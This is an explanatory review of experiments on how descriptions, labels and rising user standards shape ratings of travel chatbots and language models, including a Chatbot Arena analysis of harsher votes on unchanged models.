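Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, changed people's expectations of a travel-booking chatbot with a single phrase saying it was modelled on a particular kind of person, such as a toddler. Participants then asked the chatbot about hotels and flights from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. Five customer-support workers, who didn't know which description each participant had read, typed its replies. They used a fixed database of hotels and flights, and apologised when a question went beyond it.

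The researchers chose the descriptions by asking other people to rate how competent and warm a set of metaphors sounded. Psychologists treat competence and warmth as the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. The raters found the toddler warm but not competent, the "inexperienced teenager" neither warm nor competent, the "trained professional travel assistant" both, and the "shrewd travel executive" competent but cold. A fifth group read no metaphor. The first study analysed 140 people, after excluding 13 who suspected that the bot was human.

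Participants answered the same usability questions before and after the conversation. Afterwards, they also said how willing they were to keep using the service and to cooperate with the bot. The table gives averages on five-point scales.

| Measure | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability reported after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
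| Rise | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Intention to keep using the service | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

After use, the order reversed, and people who had expected less gave higher ratings, which is a contrast effect. Each extra point of expected usability lowered perceived performance by about 0.64 points (0.44 divided by 0.69), whereas in the earlier example, P = 0.8Q + 0.2E, higher expectations raised it. The same arithmetic gives a net effect of expectation on the intention to keep using the service of about −1.2, compared with −0.2 in the worked equation.

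Khadpe and colleagues explain this by saying that people forgive fewer mistakes in a system they expect to be competent. However, the average person in the high-competence groups was also pleasantly surprised, since usability rose from 3.10 to 3.58. So the groups differed mostly in how large the pleasant surprise was. This seems inconsistent with the Swedish survey, where pleasant surprises added little to satisfaction. One possible reason is that people judged the bot against its label, so that a score of 4 meant "very good for a toddler". If so, the ratings would have risen without the experience seeming any better.

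Warmth had a different effect. People who had read a warm description were more willing to cooperate than those who had read a cold one (4.23 against 3.85), and the net effect of expected warmth was positive, about 0.46 for each point. The researchers call this only partial support for assimilation. Warmth did not significantly affect the intention to keep using the service. People who expected a cold bot noticed that it was warmer than they had expected, and the two groups' ratings of its warmth after use were close (3.50 and 3.64).

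Participants who expected a warm bot also wrote more words and spent about four minutes longer with it. They may have been more cooperative because their conversations were better, rather than because their expectations changed how they judged a similar conversation. *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, a later study of a conversational AI, similarly found that people who believed the AI had caring motives also thought it performed better.

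### How low do expectations have to be?

A second study by Khadpe and colleagues added metaphors for levels of competence between the toddler and the trained professional. It had 120 participants, with 20 in each of five metaphor groups and 20 in a group that read no metaphor. Average intention to keep using the service was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The researchers describe a steady decline as expected competence rises, but the only significant differences between metaphors involved the toddler.

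Modest understatement therefore made little difference. Describing the bot as a young student instead of a professional raised the intention by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance in groups of 20. People who had read no metaphor thought the bot was about as competent as a recent graduate, so calling it a toddler was an extreme understatement. An effect that appears only with extreme understatement fits the assimilation-contrast model, but the study found no sign of the gain the model predicts from slight overpromising.

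Other experiments only partly support the idea that disappointment lowers evaluations. Mark Grimes, Ryan Schuetzler and Justin Giboney told some of their 175 participants that they were talking to a human and others that they were talking to a chatbot, and varied how well the agent could hold a conversation. According to the summary in Bauer College of Business' *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction* (2021), people expected more of a supposed human, and violating expectations affected their evaluations more than meeting them did. Better conversational ability also improved evaluations, and people with low expectations were less affected when the agent fell short.

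Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, got a different result with embodied agents, which have a face or body on a screen. A bad interaction was no worse for people who had expected a better one than for people who had expected a bad one. The video disc player experiment had much the same result.

Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments, reported in *Artificial Normality*, that people reacted less negatively to minor errors by a more humanlike agent because the errors seemed normal. Raising expectations of humanness can thus make small mistakes more forgivable while also raising the standard for conversation.

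Research on language models also suggests that the 2020 contrast effect may not carry over. In a 2025 study of chat search, *Trapped by Expectations*, the share of a person's prompts that exceeded expectations correlated at only 0.17 with satisfaction with the whole session. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that overselling a language model raised its ratings before use, and that this advantage shrank with use but did not disappear.

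### Promising less, and what it costs

Two kinds of advice follow from these experiments. One is to tell users the truth about an assistant's limits, as the gauge in the email experiment did. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, part of a guidebook for designers, recommends being open about capabilities and limitations. It argues that a warning may reduce trust in one prediction but increase use in the long run, because users are less likely to trust the system too much and then feel let down. The other advice is to understate the product, as the toddler metaphor did, so that it exceeds people's expectations.

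Being honest about an assistant's limits does not always please users. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) found that showing users how a search assistant worked made violations of their expectations steadier but lowered their satisfaction. This may be because an explanation can reveal faults that users would otherwise have missed.

Understatement has a larger drawback, which Khadpe and colleagues measured in a third study. They described the bot to 80 new people, who didn't use it, and asked how likely they were to try it and to use it long term. High-competence metaphors averaged 2.95 and low-competence ones 1.5. The trained professional scored 3.35 and the toddler 1.63. The description that had produced the happiest users in the first study put most people off trying the bot.

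This can outweigh the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people read about a bot. If 30% try the version described as a professional and half of them stay, the company has 150 users. If 10% try the version described as a toddler, it has at most 100 users, even if they all stay. Promising less helps the company only if it deters few people, or if people have to use the product anyway, as employees often do.

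Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent description and lowering their expectations once the conversation begins. The bot could say that it is still learning to answer such questions, or introduce itself as a trainee who will become a professional. They tested neither idea. They also asked people to rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots, and found that all five projected high competence. Tay, which trolls targeted and Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours, also projected little warmth, while Microsoft's more successful Xiaoice projected a lot. The researchers warn that metaphors alone can't explain what happened to these products.

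The gain from understatement may also be short-lived. Conversations in the experiment lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and using a bot to book travel was new to most people. If each use closed half the gap between expectations and experience, the low-competence groups' surprise of 1.61 points would fall to about 0.4 by the third session. A company could then renew the surprise only by improving the product or by lowering the expectations of users who already knew how well it worked.

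Participants in the first two studies also could not refuse the bot because of its description, since the researchers had assigned it to them and were paying them to use it. Outside an experiment, a modest description also changes who rates the bot. The few people who try a travel bot that its maker compares to a toddler may be unusually curious or patient, while more demanding customers never rate it. Its average rating could then rise because of who rates it, as well as through contrast with low expectations.

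## The same language model presented as a flagship or as an old model

In the travel experiment, the researchers had invented both the bot and its descriptions, so participants could not judge it by reputation. With real language models, people may already know the names, release dates and leaderboard positions. Morabito and colleagues tested how much such information affects people's opinions by telling participants they would use one model and giving them another. For example, some participants read that they were about to use GPT-5 and then used GPT-3.5.

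### How the experiment worked

The researchers used three models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4), and ranked the models in each family as bottom, middle and top tier. Each participant first read a landing page for one model, the shown model, and then exchanged messages with the source model, which was sometimes a different model. The researchers paired each source model with each shown model from its own family, which gave 18 combinations with nine people in each.

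The 162 participants, all online workers in the US, formed three equal groups. The oversold group saw a description of a higher-tier model than the one they used, the undersold group saw one of a lower-tier model, and the matched group saw an accurate description. The landing page described the model by its name, release year, knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends), and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the models' positions on Chatbot Arena's leaderboards.

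Everyone then did the same three tasks in the same order, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task earned $10.

Participants filled in two questionnaires both before and after the tasks. The first covers usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale, and comes from a standard model of why people adopt technology. The second, which roboticists developed, covers perceived intelligence on a seven-point scale between paired words such as "foolish" and "sensible". Before the tasks, the usefulness questions were about the future ("I think that I will find this chatbot useful"), so the answers measure expectation. Afterwards they were about the past, so the answers measure perceived performance.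 Neither questionnaire measures satisfaction, so the experiment can't directly estimate the coefficients in the satisfaction equation.

The researchers had GPT-5 score the quality of each participant's final entries from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task. For the acronyms, the criteria were amusement, novelty, coherence and inoffensiveness. GPT-5 scored each entry three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

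### A head start before use

The landing page affected people's first impressions. The table counts the tiers as 1 (bottom), 2 (middle) and 3 (top).

| Group | Average tier used | Average tier shown | Usefulness expected (1–5) | Intelligence expected (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 2.67 | 1.33 | 3.96 | 4.79 |

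Underselling changed expectations more than overselling did. Undersold participants expected a clearly less intelligent model than matched participants did, but oversold participants did not differ significantly from matched ones on either questionnaire. The researchers did not correct their p-values for multiple tests. With six comparisons before use, a simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. The difference in expected intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups meets this threshold (p = 0.0009), but the difference in expected usefulness does not (p = 0.029).

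The order of events is also unclear. Morabito and colleagues attribute these gaps to the landing page, but they describe giving the first questionnaires before participants saw it. If that order were right, the page couldn't have caused the gaps. A gap as large as the one in expected intelligence would rarely arise by chance, so the description is probably a mistake.

### Did the head start survive?

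After the tasks, undersold participants raised their ratings and oversold participants lowered theirs. Matched participants lowered theirs slightly, even though they had read an accurate description. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, which is the basis for the title of their paper, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*.

The paper does not test the gap that remained between the groups after use. It gives the average change in each group but no group's average rating after use, and the comparisons in its appendix cover only the ratings before use. A plot of the ratings before and after use combines all three groups.

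The researchers show that ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth. The more a model had been undersold, the more its ratings rose, even after accounting for its actual tier. But the same pattern would appear if the initial advantage from a better description had disappeared completely. Suppose two people use the same model, one told it is a flagship and the other told it is an old model. If their ratings start at 4.5 and 3.5 and both end at 4, the changes are −0.5 and +0.5, so the changes depend on the description even though the final ratings do not.

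The oversold group also had weaker models, by more than a tier on average. This makes the changes in each group hard to interpret, because undersold participants had better models to be pleased about. If quality affects people's impressions at all, weaker models should also lower the oversold group's final ratings, so any remaining lead over the undersold group would understate the effect of the description. A direct test would compare the final ratings of people who saw the top tier with those of people who saw the bottom tier. Each of these groups used all six models equally often, so any difference could only come from the page or from chance.

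Morabito and colleagues argue that a gap that remains after the tasks goes against expectation-disconfirmation theory, which they take to predict that experience will erase the effect of the initial description. The theory doesn't require this to happen within an hour or so. If people's impressions moved halfway towards the model's true level after each task, a gap of 0.67 points would shrink to 0.34, 0.17 and then 0.08 over the three tasks. Assimilation, which is part of the theory, would also leave a lasting effect. The experiment had only one session, so it can't show whether the gap disappears over weeks of use.

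### Quality followed the model

The real model affected the quality of people's work, but its description had no detectable effect. Moving up one tier raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step from undersold to matched to oversold raised it by 0.14, which was not significant (p = 0.276). The effect of tier was significant for the job application and the acronyms but absent for the pictures, probably because the same image generator, DALL-E 3, drew every picture from the source model's instructions.

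The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the 0.14 of about −0.11 to 0.38, so descriptions could still have an effect on quality nearly as large as a one-tier difference. The interval is wide partly because the group a person was in and the tier they used had a correlation of −0.67, since top-tier models can't be oversold and bottom-tier models can't be undersold.

The description changed how people worked. In the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages in quick succession, and the acronyms they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording as those of undersold participants. Undersold participants wrote longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. The groups were therefore rating somewhat different experiences, even when they used the same model.

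### What predicted the change in impressions

Morabito and colleagues next asked why some people's impressions improved and others' worsened. They tested three possible predictors separately: the quality score, how well the model had met expectations, and the change in self-efficacy, meaning a person's confidence that they could do the task with the chatbot. After each task, participants rated whether the model fell short of, met or exceeded their expectations. Because each predictor was tested alone, the standardised coefficients are the same as correlations.

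| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in self-efficacy | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The coefficients for expectations met and self-efficacy are all significant at p < 0.001 and would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The coefficients for quality are not significant. The researchers conclude that experience changes people's impressions of a model but its output does not.

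The change in the usefulness rating is a difference score for disconfirmation, and "expectations met" is the direct question about it. The result for expectations met therefore shows that two measures of the same gap agree moderately well. The researchers correctly argue that the measures differ in scale, timing and subject, but the agreement doesn't show what causes a good impression.

Self-efficacy does not seem to be a fully independent predictor, although they describe it as one because it concerns the user and not the model. After each task, participants answered self-efficacy items such as "I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot". Someone who agrees with that is likely to agree that the chatbot was useful, since both answers express satisfaction with how the task went.

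Another explanation for the lack of a relationship with quality is that the quality scores were noisy. Three human raters scored a sample of the entries, and the average correlation between any two of them was about 0.30. GPT-5's scores correlated with the raters' average to the same degree. This correlation was higher for the pictures (0.58), where raters had a target to compare against, than for the job applications (0.17) and acronyms (0.16). It was also higher for people who had used Claude models (0.48) than for those who had used GPT models (0.18).

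Noise of this kind can hide a substantial effect. The model's tier explained about 7% of the variation in quality scores, a correlation of about 0.27. Suppose that tier also correlated at 0.4 with the change in impressions, and that the rest of the variation in the scores was irrelevant to users. The quality scores would then correlate with the change at only 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.11, the same as the figure for intelligence in the table. A comparison of people's final ratings by the model they had really used would have been more informative.

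Even a perfect score might not reflect what a user notices. Participants saw only their own conversation, so they could not know that other people had produced funnier acronyms with a better model.

Participants' answers about expectations also depended on the task. In the averages below, 1 means falling short of expectations, 2 means meeting them and 3 means exceeding them.

| Task | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
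|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a picture | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Writing a job application | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Inventing acronyms | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 |

All three groups were disappointed with the pictures and about equally pleased with the job applications. The average rating for the pictures is 0.7 points lower than for the applications, while the largest difference between groups within a task is 0.39 points. The task therefore affected ratings more than the landing page's description of the assistant did.

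Only the acronym task showed a significant difference between groups (p = 0.013), and it would not be significant after a correction for the six tests in that part of the analysis. The task was the most open-ended and came last, so the researchers can't tell whether descriptions matter more for subjective work or have an effect that builds up over a session. Participants whose model was undersold also used better models, which could explain some of the difference.

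### Why the toddler did better and the old model did not

In the travel experiment, low-competence metaphors led to higher ratings after use, a contrast effect. Morabito and colleagues report the opposite effect, assimilation, for language models, with oversold participants keeping some of their lead in ratings. The comparison is uneven because only the travel paper includes each group's ratings after use.

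If the lead lasted, the size of the difference in expectations could explain why the two results differ. The metaphors moved expected usability by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, while the landing pages moved expected usefulness by only 0.25. Under the assimilation-contrast model, the toddler metaphor would produce contrast and the old-model landing page would not.

The tasks may also have mattered. A travel bot either finds a flight to Berlin or doesn't, but people can easily disagree about whether an acronym is funny, so the description can influence their judgment more. The travel bot also exceeded even the high expectations, whereas the language models disappointed people on the pictures.

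Both experiments support the weaker claim, although expectations shifted ratings in opposite directions in the two. Neither supports the strong claim, under which oversold participants should have given lower ratings than undersold ones, because they expected more and used worse models.

### Other experiments with labels

A few other recent experiments gave people the same system, or the same text, with different labels. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both had the same invented name and were secretly GPT-4o mini. About half of the participants also saw an energy label, which favoured the three-star model. Of those who saw it, 39.3% chose that model, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't.

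Among the 173 people who saw the energy label, those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star model (median 5.33 versus 6.00) and rated their model's quality lower (median 5.00 versus 5.33). Both differences are statistically significant. The two groups sent a similar number of messages of similar length, so differences in usage probably don't explain the result.

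This looks like assimilation in satisfaction itself, which the landing-page experiment did not measure. But the participants chose their model, so the groups could have differed from the start. People who were less enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to give up two stars to save energy. Those who did also knew they had turned down a supposedly better model, which could have made them less satisfied, as Mackoy found with voters and the candidates they rejected.

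A label's advantage can also disappear. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people did a pointing task that measures how quickly someone can hit a target. Participants expected to perform better when they believed AI was helping them, but their ratings after the task did not differ between conditions. Most still reported noticing some AI support and generally liked it. Perhaps the ratings did not differ because people can feel directly whether they are hitting a target, much as viewers of the video disc player could see whether its picture was sharp.

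Morabito and colleagues cite two 2026 papers for the idea that comparisons between models partly reflect the models' reputations. In one of them, *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments (N = 1260) in which short statements raised or lowered expectations before people and language models judged suggestions of equal quality. Both judged the suggestions more favourably when expectations were higher, which is again assimilation. Their judgments also became more distorted as the gap between expectations and actual performance grew. These results support a general effect of expectations, but the experiments used priming statements rather than the names of rival models.

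The other paper is less relevant. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow or green trustworthiness labels. Greener labels increased trust, acceptance and intention to use the products, but did not affect ratings of the brand. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust. People rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label, so they seem to assume average trustworthiness when they have no information. Nobody used the products, so the experiment measured only expectations.

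The clearest evidence that a label can change a rating concerns text labeled as human or AI. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), raters could not tell human and AI texts apart without labels. With labels, they preferred text marked "Human Generated" to text marked "AI Generated" by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. The raters had no preference without labels, so the labels must have caused it.

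None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model's name on ratings. The landing page experiment comes closest, but the page combined the name with a release year and capability scores. Participants' general experience with chatbots made no difference to the page's effect. Morabito and colleagues did not ask what participants already thought of the particular models, so they could not distinguish someone who had long disliked GPT-4 from someone who had never heard of it.

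### What blinding removes

The paper's broadest claim is that user evaluations, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself. The experiment can't support "at least as much", because it doesn't compare the effects of the description and the real model on final ratings. It also differs from leaderboard voting, because each participant saw a description of one model and rated that model alone, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena compare two unlabelled answers.

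When raters can see the models' names, expectations can change which model wins a comparison. Suppose that a famous name raises the expectation for one answer by 3 points. In the earlier version of the equation with 30% assimilation, S = 0.63Q + 0.07E, the name adds 0.21 points of satisfaction, which would make up for a quality deficit of a third of a point. This advantage would matter mainly when the models are closely matched, and hiding the names removes it.

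Blinding works only if voters can't find out which model they are reading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 private models from 10 providers by asking anonymous models on Chatbot Arena who they were. The same question failed to identify another 14. The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so asking it can't easily bias the ranking. A frequent user of one assistant might still recognise its phrasing or layout, and Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that an anonymous protocol fails when users can work out the model's identity from the answer.

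A preference for a particular style can also survive blinding without anyone recognising the model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. The judges favoured their own answers either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own answers 0.78 positions too high without names and 0.54 positions too high with them. Across all eight judges, showing the names reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions, so the preference came mainly from the text. People who use one assistant every day could similarly come to prefer its style, and blinding would not remove that preference.

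However, false names can have a large effect on automated judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's texts under true names, false names and no names. Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11.32% to 51.35%. The score for Claude's text fell from 60% under its true name to 18.48% when labelled "Gemini". People may react differently from models, but these results matter to companies that use models as judges to save the cost of human ratings.

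Blinded voters still judge models by the standard they apply to assistants in general, and this affects how often they choose "both are bad". We can't learn much about this standard from the landing-page experiment, because it changed what people expected of one model but not their experience of other models.

Most ratings that companies collect inside their own products are not blind. Someone who presses thumbs-down in ChatGPT knows they are using ChatGPT, and may know which version. Morabito and colleagues' warning therefore applies more to these ratings than to leaderboard votes. They suggest asking users a few questions about their expectations alongside each rating, so that analysts can take the answers into account. Users would have to answer these questions before seeing the assistant's response, which is a lot to ask when pressing a thumbs button takes a second.

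## Chatbot Arena: harsher votes on models that had not changed

If people's standards for assistants in general rise, an old model should get harsher votes over time, even from voters who don't know which model wrote the response.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for harsher voting over time in 1,260,967 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Every vote compared two models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. That share averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

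### How a vote works

LMSYS, a research organisation that grew out of a university collaboration, launched Arena in spring 2023. A visitor types any question, reads answers from "Model A" and "Model B" side by side, and can continue the conversation until she has a preference. She can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad".

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many people to score answers on the same scale. The "both are bad" button brings back that difficulty, because each visitor decides how poor an answer must be to count as bad.

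The site draws each pair of models for the visitor, favouring models of similar strength because those comparisons are the most uncertain. LMSYS published a log of 1.8 million votes so that others could reproduce its leaderboard. For each vote, the log gives the two models, the button pressed, the time, a code for the voter, and details such as the language of the question and the length of the answers. It doesn't include the text of any question or answer.

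Chen and colleagues treated 106 of the 129 models in the log as frozen. Of these, 33 were dated snapshots, which companies promise not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 from 13 June 2023. The other 73 were open-weight models, whose developers had released the numbers that define the model as a single download. The researchers left out the remaining 23 because they had names that could refer to a changing product, such as "gemini-pro", or because they searched the web.

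### The same pairs, months apart

Fourteen pairs of frozen models each received at least fifty votes between May and October 2023 and at least fifty more between February and August 2024. One pair was gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, both among the best models available in 2023. Others consisted of small open-weight models.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

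To use all 2,231 frozen pairs, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each pair its own baseline:

share rejecting both = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are. Without it, the average would fall whenever Arena replaced a weak model with a strong one. The slope β reflects only changes in the verdicts on the same two models. It was 1.71 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 2.1). In August 2024, the rate of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs was 17.8 percentage points higher than in May 2023.

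The 17.8 estimate is less certain than the result from the fourteen pairs, because few pairs lasted for the whole period. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of the votes were on pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less. The regression builds a fifteen-month trend by linking many short, overlapping comparisons, so a small error in the same direction in each one would add up. Pairs that lasted at least three months gave a slope of 1.54 points a month. Those that lasted at least six months gave 1.10, which is still 13 points a year, but they were mostly open-weight models from 2023 and may differ from the rest in other ways.

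### Rejecting both answers and choosing the better one

Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a simple model. A voter perceives the quality of the two answers as qa and qb, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold r. She votes "both are bad" when both qa and qb are below r, and otherwise picks the better answer. If two voters both rate the answers 6 and 4, the one with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer and the one with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though they agree that the first is better.

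The threshold r follows from the satisfaction equation if a voter rejects an answer when her satisfaction, S = 0.9P − 0.2E, is below some fixed level k. She then rejects answers with P below r = (k + 0.2E)/0.9, so r rises by about 0.22 for every extra point of expectation. Her preference between the two answers doesn't change, because E cancels out.

A higher threshold can still change how often the stronger model wins the remaining votes, because comparisons in which voters reject both answers no longer count. Suppose model X's answers are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10, and model Y's any quality from 0 to 8. X gives the better answer 60% of the time. When the threshold r is 4, voters reject both answers in 20% of comparisons, and X wins 62.5% of the rest. When r is 5, they reject both in 31%, and X wins 64.5% of the rest. Raising r from 4 to 5 therefore increases rejections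 by 11 percentage points but X's share of the wins by only 2.

The votes from 2024 follow this pattern closely. The researchers ranked models by Bradley–Terry ratings, which infer each model's strength from its wins and losses against all the others. When voters preferred one answer over the other, they chose the stronger model's answer about two-thirds of the time. From January to August 2024, the estimated trend in this share was 0.00 percentage points a month, and the confidence interval allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the whole period. Meanwhile, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

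In 2023 the ranking was less steady. After the first few months, the stronger model's share was 9.4 points below its May level. It then recovered somewhat, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Few people voted in those early months, and they judged only a small set of models. The evidence that relative judgments stayed stable while absolute ones changed therefore comes from about nine months of data.

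The stable ranking helps rule out careless voting. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, a 2024 paper, suggests that some Arena users may vote without much thought because the site gives them no incentive to vote well, but notes that nobody can estimate how many. Careless voters would push the stronger model's share towards a half, which didn't happen in 2024. Random clicking also couldn't produce the rise, because even if every voter had pressed one of the four buttons at random, "both are bad" would have received 25% of the votes, only 8 points above its average.

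A habit of pressing "both are bad" just to see the models' names would be harder to detect, because it wouldn't affect the ranking. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times did reject both answers more often, by 2.6 points. But such a habit wouldn't explain why people's first votes also became harsher.

The share of ties is harder to reconcile with the threshold model, which doesn't include them. If two equally mediocre answers used to get a "tie", they should be the first to get "both are bad" as the standard rises. But ties stayed at about 19% of votes, and the share of decisive votes fell by nearly as much as the share of "both are bad" votes rose. Perhaps voters mostly choose "tie" when both answers are good.

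### Harder questions, altered models and page changes

Voters might also have rejected more answers because the answers were worse, which could happen if people asked harder questions or companies changed how they ran the frozen models. Changes to Arena's page might also have affected how people voted. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways to test these explanations. The slope was positive every time, between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month, and statistically significant in all but one case. The table gives some of the results.

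| Analysis | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the question's language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Only easy English questions in a single turn | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only open-weight models | 2.12 |
| Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Only changes within periods between major page updates | 2.61 |
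| Only changes within periods between any page updates | 1.03 |
| Without the final week | 1.56 |

The most serious rival explanation is still that users began asking harder questions. Harder questions would lower the quality of both answers, so more people would reject both while the ranking stayed the same. The result for easy questions counts against this, but it depends on how well the tags in the log measure difficulty. A language model gave each question up to seven tags for features such as needing specialist knowledge or problem-solving. A request to sort a list and a request to repair a large program could both be tagged for code and problem-solving, even though the second is much harder.

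The measured features of the questions also explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues estimate that unmeasured features would have to be 36 times as strongly related to the date as the measured ones to remove the trend. That estimate assumes that a complete description of the questions would explain little more of the variation than the measured features do. If a complete description could explain 10%, unmeasured features as strongly related to the date as the measured ones would reduce the slope to 0.98. If it could explain 23%, they would remove the trend.

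A direct check would need the same question asked at different dates. The log has no text, so the researchers couldn't match identical questions or read the answers. It does mark questions that many people asked, and the slope among those was 1.61, but they had few votes and this was the only result that wasn't statistically significant.

A company can also keep a model's version fixed but change its hidden instructions or limit the length of its answers. Open-weight models and dated models both show the trend, so a single company's decisions can't explain it. Chen and colleagues also measured answer length, which should reveal some of these changes, and found it stable in only 8 of the 40 models they checked. Answers from gpt-4-0125-preview, for instance, shortened by about 4% a month, while those from llama-3-70b-instruct lengthened by about 6%.

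Either someone changed how these models ran, or people were asking them different kinds of question. Either possibility weakens the assumption that only the voters changed. The slope was lower, at 1.16, for models with stable answers, so such changes may account for part of the main result. However, the stable models received only about 42,000 of the votes and cover different periods from the rest.

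Changes to the voting page matter less. LMSYS changed the page's code 56 times, 11 of those times substantially. The share of "both are bad" votes moved by an average of 1.6 percentage points around those 11 changes, and by the same amount around dates with no major change.

The share did jump at other times. On 7 August 2024, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share rose by 8.7 points. It also rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points when an improved GPT-4 Turbo arrived a month earlier. A standard that rises gradually can't explain jumps of this size within days. Some of them may reflect publicity that brought in different visitors. The trend remains without the August surge, but the figure of 17.8 points for August 2024 includes it.

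### The same voters and new ones

A change in the mix of raters could also explain the rise, as it did for the prize-winning books. Arena's first visitors may have been enthusiasts, and later ones more sceptical.

Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing voters with themselves over time. About 24,500 voter codes appeared in the log over at least a month. They made up 6% of all codes but accounted for 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. Their share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month, slightly faster than among all voters.

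Some codes have two votes on the same pair, more than a month apart. These repeat votes are the closest the data come to asking one person the same thing again, although the questions still differed. Among them, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a wide confidence interval of about 1 to 3.6 because the estimate uses fewer than 12,000 votes.

The code comes from the internet address behind each vote, so it identifies a network or device, not a person. A university or an office can keep one address for years while the people using it change. The comparison relies on addresses that last for months, which may belong to shared networks more often than typical addresses do. The comparison therefore reduces the composition effect but does not eliminate it.

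Later newcomers were also harsher. Among first votes from each code, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than one in May 2023. These voters had no recorded history on the site, so they must have formed their standard elsewhere, perhaps by using ChatGPT or hearing about it.

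The composition effect could explain this result, since the people who discovered Arena in 2024 may always have been harder to please. The returning voters are better evidence that individuals changed, while the newcomers are better evidence that Arena didn't cause the change. If the same influence affected both groups, it came at least partly from outside the site.

### Using frozen models as a reference

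Chen and colleagues looked at the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For seventeen of them, "both are bad" votes rose significantly in the pairs that included the model. The average rise was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

The researchers then tried to remove the rise from each model using only battles between other frozen models. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of one model's battles in March and 20% in June. If the share rose by 4 points over the same months in battles without this model, only 1 of the 5 points needs a separate explanation. After this adjustment, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, down from 1.40. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

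This correction, which the researchers call re-anchoring, works whatever caused the common drift, so it can't be used to identify the cause. If everyone had started asking harder questions, the drift would also have appeared in battles between other models, and the subtraction would have removed it. The correction would fail if the new questions hurt some models more than others, for example if more people asked for code and one model was unusually bad at it.

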